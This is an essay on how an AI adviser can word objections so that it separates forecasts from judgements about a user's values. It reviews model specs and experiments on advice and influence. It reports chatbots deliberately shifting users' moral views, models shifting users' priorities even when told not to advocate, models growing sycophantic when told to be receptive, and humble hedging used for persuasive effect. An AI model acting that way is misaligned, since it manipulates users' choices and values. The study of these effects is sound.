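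The hedges in the first paragraph all concern the forecast. The loss of the savings has no hedge because it follows from the budget. "What I can't tell from the budget" introduces the uncertainty about the user's values, and the two conditionals give the consequence of each answer. The closing question makes it clear that the decision is the user's, which "it's your life" in the second reply only appeared to do.

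The reply isn't perfectly neutral, because "glad" is warmer than "bother you" and comes first. A more cautious assistant might reverse the order or change the tone, though any natural sentence will be somewhat unbalanced. The reply is about 120 words long, and in a much longer one the forecast might be easy to miss.

If the user answers that losing the savings would bother them more, the assistant should say "Then I'd keep the job" and stop there. Repeating that the decision depends on their values would suggest that the assistant hadn't listened.

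### When a value flag is honest

A value flag is a claim about what the assistant knows, so it is honest only if the assistant is actually unsure in a way that affects the verdict. In the case of the café funded by a loan against the home, "I don't know how much security matters to you" is literally true. But if the assistant adds it to soften the objection, the user will reasonably but wrongly infer that some ordinary answer could justify the plan.

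When the assistant flags uncertainty about the user's values, it also has to name the value at stake. Almost every decision depends on somebody's values, so the user learns very little from "it depends on your values." If the assistant instead says "It depends on whether you'd be glad to have run the café even if it closed," the user can answer, or reply that this isn't what they care about.

Even a named value may need to be split into more specific ones. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) includes a sample conversation with a product manager who wants more "meaningful" work. The assistant lists four things this could mean: helping people the user cares about, working on something important for the world, having more ownership, or building something from scratch. It points out that these lead to different next steps. "Independence" probably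 needs to be split in the same way before a café owner can say how much of it they want.

The last condition is that the assistant follows the same rule when it likes the plan. In the original case, an assistant that wrote "Go for it!" would be wrong for about 45% of users in the assumed range, and it would have no more information about *w* than one that objected. If the assistant flagged uncertainty about values only when it objected, users would soon learn to read "it depends what matters to you" as a polite no.

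The assistant should require the same amount of doubt to flag an objection as to flag an agreement, but flags need not be equally common in both cases. Somebody planning a café probably values independence more than most people do, and in the version of the case that allows for this, opening is wrong for only 18% of users. The assistant then has more reason to doubt its verdict when it objects than when it agrees, so an honest assistant would flag more of its objections.

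A harder problem is that developers may want an assistant to flag uncertainty about a user's values because of how this affects the user. For example, a company might train its assistant to say "I don't know how much this matters to you" so that fewer users give up their plans merely because an AI disapproved. It's not obvious that a sentence chosen for its effect can still be honest.

An adviser can arguably choose a true statement for its effect and still be honest. Advisers always have to choose among true statements, and they usually have some effect in mind. Because many patients feel pressed to agree, a surgeon may tell them that they are free to get a second opinion. The surgeon's motive doesn't make the statement false, and most patients would be happy to learn of that motive.

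On the other hand, a flag is supposed to be evidence that the assistant is unsure. If the assistant would add one whether or not it was unsure, the user can't learn anything about its uncertainty from the flag, and even a true flag is true only by luck. The scoring instructions in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* create this risk because they reward hedges for making people less inclined to argue. Sounding humble might even make an adviser more persuasive, which would give a developer who wanted more influence a reason to use the same words.

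It seems acceptable for an assistant to decide whether to mention its uncertainty about a user's values based on the effect of mentioning it, but it should claim to be uncertain only if it is. We can test this without settling a language model's motives by asking whether it would stop mentioning uncertainty if the user's values were known or made no difference to the decision. If it would continue, the mention is a habit of speech and doesn't report real uncertainty.

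Another useful test is whether the assistant could explain the flag to the user. Saying "I'm mentioning this because I don't want you to drop the café just because I have doubts" would not spoil the flag's effect and might improve it, but saying "I'm sounding unsure so that you'll trust the rest of what I say" would spoil it. The deliberately lowered forecast also fails this test.

### What developers and researchers ask for

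OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain of, and human agency, a separate value, means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The Spec therefore covers both parts of a good objection, but under different values.

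Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports an example from the new version that goes further. When someone is comparing job offers, the model may use a priority that the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it states this assumption and lets the person correct it. For the café, that would mean writing "I'm assuming that you still want to retire early" before advice that depends on it.

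*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by thezvi, quotes at length the passage closest to the café example. In it, OpenAI warns that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants is substituting its own judgement for theirs. The model may consider how the user would respond if they saw overlooked consequences or had more time to think, and may raise these points, for example before the user sends an angry email. But the choice still belongs to the user, however well the model guesses where their thinking will end up.

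An assistant could easily make this mistake about the café. It might predict, perhaps correctly, that the user will care more about security in ten years. It can share that prediction, which the user may find useful, but it can't treat the prediction as the user's answer and conclude that the plan is a mistake.

Another quoted example covers the opposite direction, where a user's values shouldn't affect how the assistant reports facts. A user who once said they were a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision. The good reply describes the decision and gives the views of both supporters and critics, while the bad one slants the description towards the user's politics without saying so. By the same reasoning, a user's love of cafés shouldn't change the 60%.

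These rules don't settle how to word an objection. A model could be truthful about its uncertainty and respect the user's choice, yet still combine its confidence about the facts and its uncertainty about the user's values in one unclear statement. For example, "There's about a 30% chance you'll regret this, but it's up to you" is both calibrated and respectful, but it doesn't separate the two.

According to thezvi, many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model much. In one, the model is about to order pad thai when it finds a severe peanut allergy mentioned in an old order, and it asks whether to add a note, which few people would object to. A user who might reasonably prefer the riskier option would be a better test. The Model Spec describes an aim, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI acknowledges its current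 models don't fully reflect it.

*On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, had already called for something more explicit. It objects to models that just present both sides of a controversy. The writer would prefer a model to identify which claims are empirical and which are value judgements, especially when values conflict. The passage is about politics, but a model following the same instruction would have identified "reckless" in the second reply as a value judgement.

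Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies more on character and virtue than on rules of action, as thezvi points out. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic wants Claude to express neither more nor less confidence than it has, and to respect people's right to reach their own conclusions. As with OpenAI's principles, the model has to work out for itself that these two aims apply to different parts of the same objection. A general rule about confidence applies to both the judgment "this is a mistake" and the prediction "this will close", so Claude could follow it by attaching one well-chosen "probably" to the whole verdict.

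Forethought, a research organisation, offers draft text that a developer could add to such a document. The author spent a couple of days on it and calls the conclusions very tentative. The draft describes the assistant as an adviser rather than a decision-maker. Under the draft, the assistant should ask questions when it lacks context, but give a recommendation if the user wants one and it knows enough.

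The draft is clearest about values the assistant brings in itself. In one scenario, a legislative aide wants to know which health bills would pass and play well with voters. The assistant answers on those terms, then says it will "flag separately" a pandemic preparedness bill that does badly on both counts but could matter enormously. In another, it recommends more computing power for a company's safety researchers and admits that it is partly reasoning from benefits to society, not only from the company's near-term priorities. In both cases, the user can see which part of the advice comes from the assistant's values and set it aside.

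The instructions on disagreement are less precise. The assistant should state its view, give its reason and move on. This is good advice about length, but an assistant can follow it and still mix a forecast with a verdict, as in "I'd keep the job, because the café will probably close."

In the same scenario about computing power, the executive dismisses the safety team's worries as science fiction and says that the company has never had an important failure. This is mainly a dispute about how likely such failures are. In the model reply, the assistant says that many experts take the risks seriously and asks whether the decision should give weight to their views. The assistant never estimates the risk, so the executive can't tell how strongly it disagrees about the facts.

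### Sorting disagreements by type

Jain, Khurana and colleagues (2026), in *From Sycophancy to Sensemaking*, propose a design in which the assistant would identify what a disagreement is about before responding. They distinguish disagreements about goals (teleological), evidence (epistemic) and procedure, such as how much evidence is enough. The assistant and the user would then reconsider the goals, investigate the evidence or negotiate the rules for deciding, respectively.

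In one example, a physics teacher plans to move a student on to harder material because the student scored 85% on routine drills. But the student can't explain the idea behind the drills or apply it to swimming. The teacher and the assistant agree on the score and on the goal of real understanding. They still need to settle whether a drill score is good enough evidence of understanding. The assistant suggests a short test in which the student explains the idea and uses it in a new setting.

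A split between facts and values can miss problems with how a user is deciding. A user planning to open a café might accept the 60% estimate and know exactly what they want, but still be about to sign a five-year lease based on one afternoon's arithmetic. The assistant could object to the way they are deciding by saying, "I'm not arguing with the plan, but I'd want to see the last tenant's accounts before signing." Forethought's draft similarly encourages the assistant to ask whether a major decision should be made quickly, alone or with the current information.

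But the boundary between goals and procedure isn't always clear. Jain and colleagues list "risk tolerances" among the goals but treat clarifying "acceptable risk" as a matter of procedure. A user's willingness to lose the savings could fall under either. This overlap is hard to avoid, perhaps because, as Rudner argues, how much evidence is enough depends partly on how bad a mistake would be.

The design also blocks an important action until the expert in charge has accepted every premise it depends on, unless the expert overrides the block and the system records the risk. This seems sensible for an agent that can sign contracts on a company's behalf, but it suits private life less well. Someone opening a café with their own money shouldn't have to justify wanting one before an assistant will help with the lease.

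Other parts of the design would work in ordinary conversation. In each challenge, the assistant has to name the specific goal, expectation or rule at issue and offer a way to resolve the problem. It also shows the user what would change its recommendation. The sound reply to the café user does much of this in plain sentences.

Jain and colleagues would probably want more than plain sentences, though. They argue that a model can produce a detailed justification on demand, so a well-organised explanation doesn't prove that the reasoning behind it was well organised. A model could learn to write the sound reply, with its range and its two conditionals, without having estimated anything. They propose keeping the premises in a record outside the model, with the evidence for each and a label showing whether it is a draft, contested, committed or rejected. For the café, "60% chance of closing" would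 be one entry and "would be glad to have run it anyway" another, and only the user could confirm the second. They predict that such a record would help people judge when to rely on the assistant, but they report no experiment that tests the design.

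## Does saying "it depends on your values" reduce influence?

A value flag should make people give the assistant's verdict less weight without making them doubt the 60%. An experiment could test whether it does.

The researchers would need to know the participants' values in advance. Some days beforehand, each participant would answer questions about how much security they'd give up to work for themselves, which gives an estimate of *w*. Asking afterwards would be too late, because a conversation with a model can itself shift people's priorities, as *Deflecting the Value Compass* found. Each participant would then read one of eight replies, which combine these options:

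| Part of the reply | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | "About a 60% chance of closing" | "About a 95% chance of closing" |
| Verdict | None | "I'd keep the job" |
| Value flag | None | "It depends on whether you'd be glad to have run it even if it closed" |

Afterwards, the researchers would record what people chose, whether the choice fit the values they had reported earlier, and what they remembered the chance of closing to be.

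Counting how many people change their plans isn't enough to judge a value flag. Suppose 100 people plan to open the original café, and 45 of them would be better off keeping the job. If the verdict persuades a fifth of them whatever their values, 20 people drop the plan, 9 of them rightly and 11 wrongly. A good value flag would reduce the 11 without reducing the 9, while a flag that just made people ignore the assistant would reduce both. And if people who saw the flag remembered the reply's 60% risk as 40%, the flag would have weakened the effect of the facts too.

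No published experiment with a language model appears to have tested this as of December 2026, although several have parts of the design. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) had real stakes and recorded people's first preferences. Some of its 572 participants acted as advisers. The others entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize to keep and how much to give to a malaria charity. Some of them discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5 or another person first. Neither kind of advice changed what people did with the money, so adding "it depends on your values" would have had no influence to reduce. A decisive experiment needs a choice where advice without that statement does change what people decide.

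*Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes a field experiment at a Chinese hospital that gave randomly chosen patients access to a chatbot before they saw a doctor. The chatbot often warned against medicines, especially antibiotics and traditional Chinese medicine, but recommended diagnostic tests without such warnings. Access to the chatbot changed the care patients used and made them less likely to comply with their doctors. The experiment compared patients with and without access, but didn't vary how the chatbot worded its advice.

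*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) tested chatbots that gave 336 people the same facts about US defence spending, framed in either pacifist or fiscally conservative terms. People moved towards the chatbot's position when the frame matched their values, and sometimes moved away from it when the frame didn't. An average over everyone could hide both effects, which is another reason to record values first. Park and colleagues recorded people's values in their study of AI advisers, but measured only which adviser people preferred.

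A model can also flag a user's values without letting them affect its advice. According to *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026), a medical model may state that it considered a patient's values even though its recommendation hardly changed. If researchers only told a model to "be humble about values", they couldn't be sure what they had tested, so writing the eight replies in advance would be safer. The flag should also name a value, because general warnings may have very little effect. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), readers' trust in advice stayed high with or without a disclaimer.

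### A doctor with a favourite treatment

The closest test so far used a human adviser. In *Fostering Patient Choice Awareness and Presenting Treatment Options Neutrally* (Pieterse, Brandes and colleagues, 2021), 684 people in the Netherlands watched a video of a doctor describing two treatments and imagined being the patient. Of these, 324 had a rheumatic disease, cancer or kidney disease and watched a video about their own illness. The other 360 came from the general population.

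The researchers made four versions of the video by including or omitting two statements from the doctor. In one, he said it was important to discuss what mattered to the patient and what felt best, so that they could decide together on a suitable treatment. In the other, he said he had very good experiences with one of the treatments and that patients like this one did very well on it. A quarter of the participants heard both statements and a quarter heard neither.

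| Average result | Patient's views not mentioned | Patient's views mentioned | No favourite | Favourite stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived room for involvement (1–7) | 5.0 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| Understanding of the treatments | 39.6% | 41.5% | – | – |
| Treatment preference (0 = doctor's favourite, 10 = the other) | – | – | 5.3 | 4.7 |

Mentioning the patient's views made people feel slightly freer to take part in the decision, a statistically significant difference. Their understanding also rose slightly, but not significantly. Stating a favourite moved people's preferences 0.6 points towards it but didn't significantly change how involved they expected to be. Satisfaction and trust in the doctor didn't differ significantly either.

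Talking about the patient's views did not make people understand the treatments less well, which is encouraging for the café. But the test of understanding was hard, and the typical participant scored 11% when asked to write down the pros and cons they had heard. When most people remember so little, a slight drop in recall would be difficult to detect. The researchers also didn't ask how likely people thought each outcome was, and a vague "it depends on your values" might distort those estimates.

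The statement about the patient's views had little room to make a difference, because in every version the doctor said that there were two suitable treatments and that both had pros and cons. In the rheumatic and kidney videos, he added that they were equally effective. The researchers left this sentence out of the cancer video by mistake, and in that video, mentioning the patient's views made a larger difference to perceived involvement (5.3 against 4.9). A value flag has much more to correct when an assistant has just called the café a mistake.

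The statement also differs from a value flag because the doctor never says he is unsure what the patient wants, or names a value the choice depends on. He also gives a reason for his favourite, since "patients like you do well on this" is a claim about results. Some of the people who moved towards his favourite may have treated that claim as evidence, so the 0.6 points may not all be undue influence.

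People were also poor judges of how easily they were influenced. 88% said a doctor's favourite treatment would influence them at least to some extent, but their answers didn't predict their treatment preferences. Researchers testing whether saying "it depends on your values" reduces an assistant's influence should therefore measure people's choices rather than ask whether the assistant swayed them.

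### Why the missing interaction proves little

Pieterse and colleagues tested whether the doctor's preferred option had less influence on people who had just heard that their own views mattered, which is the main question for a value flag. This difference, called an interaction, was not significant, and they removed it from the analysis without reporting its size.

The statement may have protected people without the study detecting it. The researchers chose their sample size to detect changes in perceived involvement, and interactions are much harder to detect. Each average preference in the published table has a standard error of 0.16, which measures how far it might be off by chance. An interaction compares four groups, each half as large, so its standard error is about 2√2 × 0.16 ≈ 0.45. To be significant, an interaction would have to be about twice that, or 0.89 points, which is larger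 than the average effect of stating a favourite.

The favourite moved preferences by 0.6 points on average. The table below shows possible true effects consistent with this average and, for each, how often a study of this size would have found a significant interaction.

| What the statement does | Pull of the favourite without it | Pull with it | Interaction | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
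| Halves the pull | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14% |
| Removes the pull | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 76% |

The result is therefore some evidence that the statement didn't eliminate the doctor's influence, but hardly any evidence against the statement having halved it. The statement could also have increased the doctor's influence. The study would have needed about 6,900 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving.

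The café experiment would face the same problem. Suppose the verdict alone cuts the share of people who open the café by 20 percentage points, and adding a value flag halves that to 10. About 200 people would be enough to show that the verdict has an effect, but showing that the flag halves it would take about 3,100, assuming roughly half of the participants open the café. There is little point in running the experiment with a few hundred people, but recruiting 3,100 is affordable when the adviser is a language model and the task takes ten minutes.

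### When the adviser has already said it's up to you

*The impact of a physician's recommendation and gender on informed decision making* (Meinhardt, Eggeling and colleagues, 2020) comes closer to the case of an adviser who mentions the user's values and then objects anyway. The researchers asked 201 people, nearly all students, to imagine that they had torn a knee ligament, for which surgery and physiotherapy work about equally well. Participants read about both options and stated a preference. They then listened to a doctor who said the choice should rest solely on their own preference, and then recommended one of the treatments.

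On a scale from 1 (surgery) to 7 (physiotherapy), people who heard the doctor recommend surgery averaged 3.51 afterwards, while those who heard the doctor recommend physiotherapy averaged 5.64. The two groups had not differed beforehand. About 30% named the recommendation as the most important reason for their choice. People also became more certain of their decision and more satisfied with it when the doctor's advice agreed with their earlier attitude than when it didn't.

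Everyone in this study heard that the choice was theirs, so the study can't show whether hearing this reduced the doctor's influence, but it does show that a lot of influence can remain. The gap of 2.13 points is about a third of the scale, compared with 6% in the Dutch study, perhaps because an outright recommendation influences people more than a doctor's good experiences. Meinhardt and colleagues excluded people who couldn't remember what the doctor had recommended, which probably makes the gap larger than it would be among all listeners.

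They suggest that patients may assume a recommendation draws on information they haven't received. Similarly, if an assistant writes "It's your choice, but I'd keep the job", the user may reasonably think it knows something about cafés that it hasn't mentioned. A flag can't correct this by itself, so the assistant also has to give its reason or say that it has seen only the budget.

Recommendations can influence people's choices even when one option is clearly better. Gurmankin, Baron and colleagues (2002), in *The Role of Physicians' Recommendations in Medical Treatment Decisions*, gave 102 volunteers hypothetical cases in which one treatment was obviously best for their health. Doctors' recommendations, including ones against that treatment, significantly influenced what the volunteers chose.

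Observational evidence from real patients is similar. In *Physician Recommendations Trump Patient Preferences in Prostate Cancer Treatment Decisions*, Scherr, Fagerlin and colleagues (2017) followed 257 men whose cancer had not spread. According to a summary by Meinhardt and colleagues, the urologists' recommendations had more influence than the men's preferences, and the recommendations depended mainly on age and tissue findings. MDedge reported from a talk by co-author Peter Ubel that 55% of the 44 men who leaned towards monitoring the cancer before their appointment went on to have active treatment, compared with 46% of the 119 men who had no leaning.

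These men may have learned something at the appointment that gave them good reason to change their minds, so the figures don't prove that the doctors overrode their values. But if preferences had guided the decisions, the men who leaned towards monitoring should have had less treatment than the undecided men.

### Recommending an action or describing a risk

An assistant could also leave out the verdict and give only the forecast. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) tested something similar with 438 clinicians and 516 other people. Participants read eight summaries of calls to an invented crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency. They had to send either medical help or the police, and were told to call the police only if the man might turn violent.

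Some participants got no advice. Others saw a language model's output, either as a recommendation ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or as a risk flag ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence"). A risk flag describes a danger, so it is like the café forecast, not a value flag. The researchers deliberately trained one version of the model to suggest calling the police more often for African-American or Muslim men.

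The odds ratio here measures how far people followed the model, and 1 means no influence. For example, if 30% of people would otherwise call the police, an odds ratio of 3.82 raises this to about 62%, and one of 1.18 raises it to about 34%.

| Participants | Biased recommendation | Biased risk flag | Unbiased recommendation | Unbiased risk flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.82 | 0.87 | 2.74 | 1.57 |
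| Non-experts | 3.82 | 0.99 | 2.87 | 1.18 |

All four odds ratios for recommendations are statistically significant. Unlike participants who received no advice, those who received biased recommendations also became more likely to call the police for African-American and Muslim men. Biased risk flags did not significantly affect how often participants called the police or for whom.

The last column shows that clinicians still followed risk flags from the unbiased model to some extent, but non-experts did not follow them significantly. Judging by the published margins of error, the drop among non-experts from 2.87 to 1.18 is too large to be due to chance. So removing the recommendation protected non-experts from a biased model but also eliminated most of an unbiased model's influence on them. A café owner is like the non-experts, since most people open their first café with no experience of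 reading such warnings.

But besides leaving out the verdict, the risk flag gave people no probability, no reason and no account of what might happen. Someone who reads "flagged for risk" knows much less than someone who reads "about a 60% chance of closing within three years, and you'd lose most of your savings". The non-experts may have ignored the flags because they were uninformative. The experiment is good evidence that advice has less influence without a verdict, but it can't show that people would ignore a full forecast without one. The language model was GPT-2, which is very old by now, though participants saw only its short outputs.

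### Decisions that have a right answer

Removing recommendations can also lead to worse decisions. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) asked 228 critical care physicians to choose fluids and blood pressure drugs for difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Five experts had already rated every possible treatment. Physicians saw a single recommended treatment, a short list of options to consider, or a list of options to avoid. Each physician also decided one case without advice.

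| Advice | Best-rated treatment chosen | Expected if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| Recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation made significantly better decisions than those who were told which options to avoid. None of the three groups differed significantly from physicians without advice, so the study doesn't establish that the recommendations helped. It does show that a more prescriptive format doesn't necessarily make people follow bad advice. When the recommendation was poor, many physicians chose a similar treatment that the experts rated more highly. Several said the advice made them think harder about the patient. Some of those who saw several options complained of getting "opposing recommendations with similar confidence".

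The complaint is relevant to an assistant that tells a prospective café owner under what conditions to open the café and under what conditions to keep their job. Giving both options can look indecisive. The reply avoids this only if the user can tell which conditions apply to them.

Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, also found a benefit from recommendations. They tested 35 medical providers on simulated emergencies with injured children and analysed 816 decisions about whether a child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. When providers received an AI summary of the patient's information and a recommendation, their odds of deciding correctly were 1.80 times as high as without AI support. With the summary alone, the odds were 1.26 times as high, which was not a significant improvement. The difference between the two kinds of support wasn't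 significant either.

The recommendation may not explain all of the improvement. It appeared only at the end of each case, and in about a third of the decisions with this kind of support, the participant had answered and moved on before seeing it. Final answers chosen before the end of the case were right 64% of the time in this condition, compared with 55% with the summary alone. Some of that gap may arise because wrong early answers that people later corrected no longer counted as early answers.

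In both studies, the researchers could score a decision without asking the decision-maker anything. A child either needs a transfusion or doesn't, so a recommendation that moves doctors towards the right answer is useful even if they follow it blindly. *Mind the gap*, a study of prostate cancer treatment, likewise separates clear-cut medical decisions from preference-sensitive ones.

No panel of experts could rate the options for the original café in this way. Experienced restaurant owners could judge whether 60% is about right, but not whether this user would be glad to have tried. The café financed by a loan against the home is closer to the medical tasks, because keeping the job is better for practically everyone. In that case, a firm recommendation may well help people more than a neutral list of risks.

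The line between facts and values isn't always sharp. In the sepsis study, the experts gave the top rating to as many as four treatments for the same patient. One surgeon in the trauma study objected that "Many of these decisions are based on values and not data." Even a medical emergency can involve a choice between, say, a longer life and a less burdensome one, which a score for correct answers wouldn't reflect.

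### Do reasons and facts protect people?

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, found that giving reasons for a verdict does not protect users enough from its influence, even though they can reject a bad reason. They asked 1,269 people whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that would otherwise kill five people. Before answering, participants read advice for or against pushing, with or without an argument.

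| Source and form of the advice | Thought pushing was right after advice to push | Thought pushing was right after advice not to |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without argument | 77% | 23% |
| "Moral adviser", with argument | 75% | 18% |
| "Moral adviser", without argument | 78% | 19% |

The arguments made no significant difference. People followed ChatGPT about as readily as the moral adviser, even though those who followed it rated its moral authority below 3 on average, on a scale from 0 to 6. The researchers think people welcome any way out of a dilemma. A bare recommendation gives no reasons to examine, so its effect is close to a pure case of undue influence.

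Still, hardly anyone has a considered view on whether to push a stranger off a bridge, and a person who has wanted a café for twenty years would probably be harder to sway. The researchers chose this dilemma because earlier work had found that advice strongly influenced people's answers to it. The advice came from ChatGPT in December 2022, and by the time of the study, the chatbot's answers no longer favored either side.

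Facts seem to protect people better than arguments do, at least if the facts come first and cover both sides. Wegwarth, Wagner and Gigerenzer (2017), in *Can facts trump unconditional trust?*, interviewed 897 people in Germany about a cancer screening test. Half received information modelled on real leaflets, which mentioned only benefits and presented them in a flattering way. For example, a drop from five to four deaths per 1,000 people with screening can be described as a 20% reduction. The other half received the actual numbers for benefits and harms.

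Participants chose whether to have the test, and then imagined that their own doctor gave one-sided advice for or against it, without numbers. Among those whose choice went against the advice, 33.1% of people who had the leaflet information gave in, compared with 16.0% of those who had the full numbers. Clear facts roughly halved the doctor's influence without any statement about values. This is another reason not to soften the café forecast, since the 60% may be what best helps the user resist a verdict that doesn't suit them.

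The facts had also changed some people's initial choices, so the two groups who disagreed with the doctor weren't quite alike. And the doctor's advice in this study was poor. The result would be less welcome if clear numbers made people just as resistant to good advice.

Facts can still change people's minds after a recommendation. Park, Lee and Do (2025), in *Subtle Differences in Physician Communication and Substantial Impacts on Patient Decision-Making*, asked 1,229 South Koreans to imagine a minor head injury for which a brain scan had little value. When the doctor only mentioned that a scan was possible, 68.5% wanted one, and when the doctor recommended it, 76.6% did. The researchers then told those who wanted a scan about the radiation and the minimal benefit. About 55% changed their minds, whether or not the doctor had recommended the scan.

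Another part of this experiment suggests how a value flag could go wrong. Many of those who had decided against the scan then heard the doctor say that he wouldn't be liable for any problem missed without it. About 69% of them switched back, although they had learned nothing new about their heads. Similarly, a café owner who is told "It's your life, so it's your decision" might think the assistant is avoiding blame for a disaster it expects, and become more cautious. Nobody has tested this with an assistant, but the possibility is a good reason to phrase the flag as a question about the user and not as a disclaimer.

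### When modest wording persuades

A value flag could even make the verdict more influential. In psychology, conversational receptiveness means language that shows a willingness to engage thoughtfully with an opposing view. A receptive speaker hedges claims, acknowledges the other person's perspective, points out agreement and phrases things positively, but doesn't have to concede anything. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* cites work by Yeomans and colleagues (2020) that links this style with greater persuasiveness and less escalation of conflict.

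A value flag has several of the same features. "I can't tell how much the savings matter to you, and I can see why you'd want this, but I'd keep the job" admits a limit and acknowledges the user's wish before giving the verdict. The user may trust a modest adviser like this more than one that just writes "Keep the job", and follow its advice more readily. The flag would then increase the assistant's influence, though it was meant to reduce it.

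*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* somewhat supports this worry. In its experiment, 200 participants read posts by people asking whether they had behaved badly, each with two replies. Both replies said the person was in the wrong, but one was a more receptive rewrite of the other. Participants rated which reply the person would be more likely to listen to, from −2 (definitely the original) to +2 (definitely the rewrite). The average was 1.00 when a human had written the original and 0.24 when a model had, probably partly because the models' replies were already fairly receptive.

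These are guesses about how someone else would react, so they don't show that receptive replies change minds. The rewrites also weren't value flags. A friendlier reply leaves the café owner better informed if it gets them to take in the 60%, but it does harm if it gets them to adopt the assistant's view of how much security is worth.

The decisive experiment could separate these effects by adding a reply that is equally warm and modest but doesn't say the verdict depends on the user's values, such as "You've clearly put a lot of work into this budget, and I may be missing something, but I'd keep the job." If this reply and the one that flags values affect people's choices equally, their tone is probably responsible, and the information about what the verdict depends on adds little. If more people follow the flagged verdict than a blunt one, especially people whose recorded values favour opening,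 the flag is backfiring.

Receptive wording can change the advice itself as well as how people respond to it. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash to be more receptive, both models began to side with the person asking. The researchers compared each model's judgement of a story told by that person with its judgement of the same story told neutrally. A score of 0.50 means that the teller makes no difference, and higher scores mean more deference to the teller. Claude's score rose from 0.47 to 0.56, and Gemini's from 0.49 to 0.54.

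The shift almost disappeared when the models first wrote their answer and then made it more receptive in a separate step, with scores of 0.48 and 0.50. In the café case, an assistant could likewise settle the forecast and the flip point before choosing friendly wording, and then check that the finished reply still gives the risk as 60%.

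## When the conversation changes the user's values

A value flag leaves the decision to the user's priorities, which protects the user only if those priorities are still their own. Suppose someone starts with a value weight of 0.42, just below the flip point of 0.47, so keeping the job suits them slightly better than opening the original café. After they talk with the assistant for 15 minutes, mostly about being your own boss, their weight is 0.50. When the assistant asks "Which sounds more like you?", they sincerely choose the café. The assistant gave the 60% risk correctly and recommended nothing, yet the conversation moved the user past the flip point.

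### A thinking partner that gave no advice

Hearing a verdict draws people towards it, but a conversation can apparently shift their priorities even if it contains no verdict. The evidence comes from *Deflecting the Value Compass*, a September 2026 experiment with 200 US adults. The researchers preregistered it, setting out their questions and methods in advance.

Participants wrote advice for three strangers. One stranger had to choose between taking a better-paid job in another city and staying where their partner was happy. After each piece of advice, participants read short descriptions of people with different values and rated, from 1 to 6, how much they themselves resembled each person.

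Nobody used AI for the first or last dilemma. For the middle one, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The other 50, the comparison group, read a fixed text that was based on the three models' output and restated considerations already in the dilemma. The researchers told the models to act as a "thinking partner" and not to advocate values, recommend an action or settle the question.

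The main measure was how much people prioritized personal values, such as independence and success, over social ones, such as security and care for others. All three groups that talked to a model moved towards personal values.

| Model | Shift compared with reading the fixed text (points) | Shift in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Claude | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Gemini | 0.31 | 0.37 |

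Most of the shift came from self-enhancement, which covers personal success and power. Participants didn't report caring much less about other people, but that concern ranked lower relative to their other values. After the last dilemma, which took about six minutes, the differences from the comparison group had almost disappeared.

Suppose a conversation moved *w* by the same number of standard deviations. In the assumed range of 0.2 to 0.8, *w* would shift by 0.06 to 0.09, and about 11% to 15% of users would cross the café's flip point. They would lose at most 0.09 on the scale from 0 to 1, because they were already close to the flip point. This is only an illustration, since the questionnaire doesn't measure *w* and the café calculation has no score for success or power.

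The conversations also took a median of 3.7 minutes longer than reading the text, so some of the shift may come from extra time spent thinking. The researchers didn't score which option participants recommended, so we don't know whether the shift changed anyone's advice. The dilemmas belonged to strangers, and the shift could be larger or smaller when participants are deciding about their own savings.

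Participants' opinions of the model didn't significantly predict how much their views changed. So a user's finding the assistant fair and helpful doesn't show that their priorities have stayed the same.

### Deliberate persuasion that lasted two weeks

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot that tried to shift users' moral views in a particular direction. They recruited 53 young adults through the University of Hong Kong and asked them to rate, from 1 to 9, how immoral eight acts were, including a manager promoting a relative who performs badly.

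After rating each act, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes. For four of the acts, the chatbot tried to change the rating, arguing for leniency if it was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. For the other four, it chatted about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs. Participants rated each act again straight afterwards, and 47 of them did so once more about two weeks later.

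| Chatbot's aim | Participants | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter judgement | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| More lenient judgement | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| No persuasion | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The change lasted for at least two weeks. The effect size (Cohen's *d*) rose from 0.83 straight after the conversation to 1.05 two weeks later for leniency, and from 1.58 to more than 2 for strictness. But the ratings at the two times didn't differ significantly, so the study doesn't show that the change grew.

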